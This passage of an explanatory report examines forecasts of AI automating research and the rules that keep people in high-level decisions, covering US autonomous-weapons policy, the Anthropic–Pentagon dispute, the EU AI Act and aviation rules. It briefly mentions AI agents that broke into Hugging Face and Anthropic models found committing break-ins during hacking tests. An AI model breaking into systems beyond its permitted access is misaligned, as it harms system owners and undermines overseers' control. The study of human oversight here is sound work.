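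He also compares METR's findings with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and considers them several months ahead of its timeline. According to Epoch AI, *AI 2027* based its dates on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete. It extended the trend until AI became a "superhuman coder", which it expected to happen before AI automated research. Epoch AI objects that the tests behind the trend leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

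Forecasts have also moved quickly in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* recalls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Its host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a video on why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but by the time he released it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. CSET considers existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research, and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

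### Being able to decide and being allowed to

These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, so even if accurate, they would not give the date when people stop making the high-level choices. A company with a system that plans research better than its staff could still have its managers set the budget, approve each large training run and decide what to release. Better human judgment would no longer be a reason to leave those choices to the managers, but keeping people in authority still would be.

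Clark's forecast of a successor built with no human involvement comes closest to describing the end of human choice, but it could come true while people still made the high-level decisions. For example, a manager might tell a system to build a better version of itself, give it a fixed number of chips for three months and forbid it to release the result. No person would take part in the building, but people would still have chosen the goal, the resources, the limits and the stopping point, much as DeepMind's staff wrote the formula that selected AlphaStar's opponents.

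Human choice could also erode before any of these dates, because busy researchers may stop reading proposals that are usually good. Staff who approve everything Claude produces at level 4 without reading it have in practice moved to level 5, even if the index still shows level 4.

People can also keep the power to decide but find it hard to use. On 12 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR nevertheless found Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier pace in October. Amodei had the authority to slow Anthropic's research, but he had asked for a slowdown that included its rivals.

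A forecast of when human choice will end would therefore have to predict what companies, governments and customers will permit, as well as what AI can do. It would also need a measure, such as the share of research projects that begin without a person's request, or the share of an AI's proposals that people refuse after reading them. Neither company publishes these figures.

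## How rules have kept a human decision in place

Some rules require a person to make a decision even when a machine could make it. These rules cover weapons, public benefits, aircraft and trains. Several have lasted for decades, though some require little of the person.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09*, issued in November 2012, required weapon designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, kept the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The requirement was still in force in April 2026.

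The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon may then operate by itself, without a person approving each attack. For example, a commander might send a weapon to search a particular area for two hours and destroy any radar it finds. The commander has chosen the purpose, area, time limit and type of target, but the weapon picks the individual radars.

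The 2023 directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Special approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (human in the loop) | An operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (human on the loop) | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous (human out of the loop) | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

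An operator can also select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a model of tank is not enough, so a weapon programmed to destroy every tank of that model it finds counts as autonomous.

When a weapon needs special approval under the directive, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three must do so again before the military fields it. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or request an operator's input. Under these rules, people exercise much of their judgement well before any battle, as US Navy officers do when they prepare automatic behaviour for Aegis.

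The directive has large gaps. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the special approval in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against very fast or numerous attacks are exempt from that approval, even though their operators have the least time to intervene. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so it would not have covered agents like those that broke into Hugging Face even if the military had been running them. It does not bind the CIA either, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

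Its central phrase is vague as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government described "appropriate" in 2018 as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. The phrase probably lasted partly because it was vague enough for the Pentagon to accept more autonomy without rewording it.

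### Pressure on the directive

Congress has mostly asked for information. The Secretary of Defense must notify it of any change to the directive within 30 days, and a more recent law also requires notice of every waiver. But as of April 2026 Congress had not written the directive's requirements into law, so the Pentagon can change them.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, while people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means.

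A House defence bill addressed cases in which an operator formally selects a target, but from a list that an AI system has prepared. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about force.

Military leaders, meanwhile, want machines to have more autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

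Operators may also learn not to use the judgement that the directive protects. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022), a commentary by military officers, describes how many F-16 pilots switched off the automatic collision avoidance system after it took over unnecessarily. Most missions flew with it on only after several policy mandates and the arrival of a new generation of pilots. The officers propose retraining people who override AI without cause and, if that fails, removing them from work with AI. This makes sense for a system that saves pilots' lives, but an operator who could lose his post for rejecting a machine's advice too often will hesitate to reject it when it is wrong.

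MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under a Pentagon policy that took effect on 8 September 2026, people must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical software functions. The rule covers such changes to a weapon's software, even though an American weapon may select a target without a person's approval. A likely reason for the difference is that a software change can usually wait for a reviewer.

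### A supplier's limit on autonomous weapons

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter limit than the directive does. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and it reportedly asked AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

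Dario Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power them. His objection was therefore an interim one that better AI could remove. The Pentagon answered that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude, and might disable systems during an operation.

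Both arguments could be right, because AI may be too unreliable to select targets even if a supplier is the wrong party to forbid it. Chin and colleagues observe that one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. A limit built into Claude gives Anthropic some control that the military would otherwise have. But removing the limit would not guarantee that a soldier selects each target, because the directive permits autonomous weapons. The dispute was also partly about future uses, since the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

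On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August, a federal judge in California called the first designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second, two to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude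 to stop it doing authorised work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the court that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed similar decisions before.

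The rulings concern the government's power over its suppliers and do not decide whether a person should select a weapon's targets. But they make it riskier for a supplier to insist that a person do so. The June memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

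### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation was a political statement that did not define control or provide for inspections or penalties.

It also covered only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, judge an enemy's intentions or rank the possible responses. A president who had ten minutes to decide and only an AI's assessment to go on would have the authority to refuse but little basis for doing so. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had gone further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

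The statement is too recent to show much about durability, but people have decided whether to use nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons have existed. Competition creates less pressure to automate this decision than to automate missile defence. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gains little by launching a minute sooner, and launching on a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. This reason to wait would weaken if new technology let an enemy find and destroy the submarines first.

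### Decisions about citizens and employees

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes the overseer's job in more detail than the Pentagon does. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that the overseer can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
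- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

For most systems, a person on the loop would meet these requirements. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

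Nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works, because its duties have not begun. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. When the duties begin, overseers will supervise systems more than three years newer than those known when Article 14 was written.

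Other laws restrict or forbid decisions made by a machine alone. The EU has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing since a 1995 directive, and its current data protection law has done so since 2018. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone takes the same approach.

Officials can keep a ban on decisions made solely by AI while making it easier to avoid. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or refusals of government benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a 2026 revision kept the ban but allowed the department's chief AI officer to waive it, as long as the officer records the reasons and the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. The revision also changed when oversight is mandatory. It used to be required for any AI used for significant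 or final decisions, and is now required for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects.

Very little human involvement is also enough to keep a decision from being "solely" automated. Suppose a benefits office refuses 600 claims a day on a system's advice, and an official looks at each for ten seconds. The checks take 100 minutes a day, and the office can say that a person took part in every decision, even if that person has never disagreed with the system.

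### When required oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. The policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviewed suggests that people mostly cannot. The promise of oversight still makes it acceptable for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system fails, the official who approved its output can take the blame instead of the agency and the seller.

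Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 valid claims, and a new system wrongly refuses 100. The agency would struggle to defend the system without human review, so it adds a reviewer, who catches 20 of the 100 mistakes. The reviewer has improved the system, but 80 people instead of 50 now lose benefits they are entitled to. If the agency would otherwise have kept the old procedure, the oversight requirement did harm.

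Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would review this evidence before the agency could use the system. People would still make the high-level choice of whether to use the system, and they would have evidence and time to think.

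Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share many of these concerns in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), but point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. People can also explain a decision, treat the applicant with respect, slow a process down or take responsibility. They want lawmakers to state which of these jobs the person has and to provide what the job requires. An official who rarely catches errors might still be worth keeping to hear an applicant out. It is harder to justify keeping an official to take responsibility, because officials should not have to answer for errors they cannot detect.

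Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. He proposes checks on them like those democracies place on officials, such as limited terms, group decisions and further review. These checks might prevent some of the failures Green describes, but they need the same evidence Green asks for, because a second reviewer may miss what the first missed.

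Green's argument is most convincing where the promise of human review persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. It is weaker where an agency would use the system anyway, since even a reviewer who catches one error in five does some good. It also concerns people who judge a system's individual outputs, and applies much less to operators who choose its goal and limits.

### Pilots and subway conductors

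Airlines kept a human in charge of flight decisions long before any AI law existed. US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner and give the captain final authority over the flight. Crews also used to include a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better equipment eliminated those jobs one by one, and most new airliners since the 1980s have needed only two pilots. Autopilots now do most of the flying, but the captain still decides whether to depart, divert or turn back.

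Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Europe's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as flying with two. The two-pilot requirement therefore works like an interim measure that ends when regulators, rather than airlines, judge that its replacement has passed a test. Keeping two pilots does not guarantee that they will cope when they have to take over from the automation. Phillips-Levine and colleagues give the example of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged in a storm.

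On the New York subway, a human role has lasted for a different reason. On most lines, one employee drives the train and a second, the conductor, opens and closes the doors, watches the platform and makes announcements. Schulman attributes the conductor's job to union lobbying. The union has also defended it in contracts, although a few short lines run with one person. Conductors may prevent some accidents at the doors, but they do not decide where the train goes or whether the service runs, so this is an example of preserving a job rather than a high-level choice.

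### Promises that a company can withdraw

AI companies have also promised to leave certain decisions to humans. From 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

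The pledge had lasted less than two and a half years. The week the change took effect, Anthropic held to its limit on autonomous weapons, which its executives later said could cost it billions of dollars. The company was therefore willing to pay for a principle, but refusing one customer did not stop it from developing new models. Pausing while its rivals continued could have left it permanently behind them.

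A written pledge is also a poor guide to what a company will do. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July, five months after withdrawing the promise, because it had found break-ins by its own models. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

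### Why some requirements last

Human decisions have lasted longest where they take little time compared with the work they govern, as one would expect from the argument from competition. An aircraft captain has time to decide whether to divert during a flight of several hours, but a ship's crew cannot discuss each incoming missile.

Who can remove the requirement also matters. An airline cannot drop its second pilot to undercut a rival, because the same regulator binds both. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw its pledge on its own, and Homeland Security gave one of its own officials the power to waive its ban. Unions also fight any attempt to remove pilots or conductors. Nobody has a comparable stake in how long an official spends reading a claim, so those reviews can get shorter without a dispute.

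That a rule has lasted is weak evidence that it improves safety. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lasted partly because almost any weapon can meet it, and subway conductors have stayed on trains without any authority over the service. The two-pilot rule is a better model for an interim arrangement, because it gives identifiable people real authority and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove one of them. But AI regulators don't have the decades of accident records that aviation regulators have, and AI systems change faster than aircraft.
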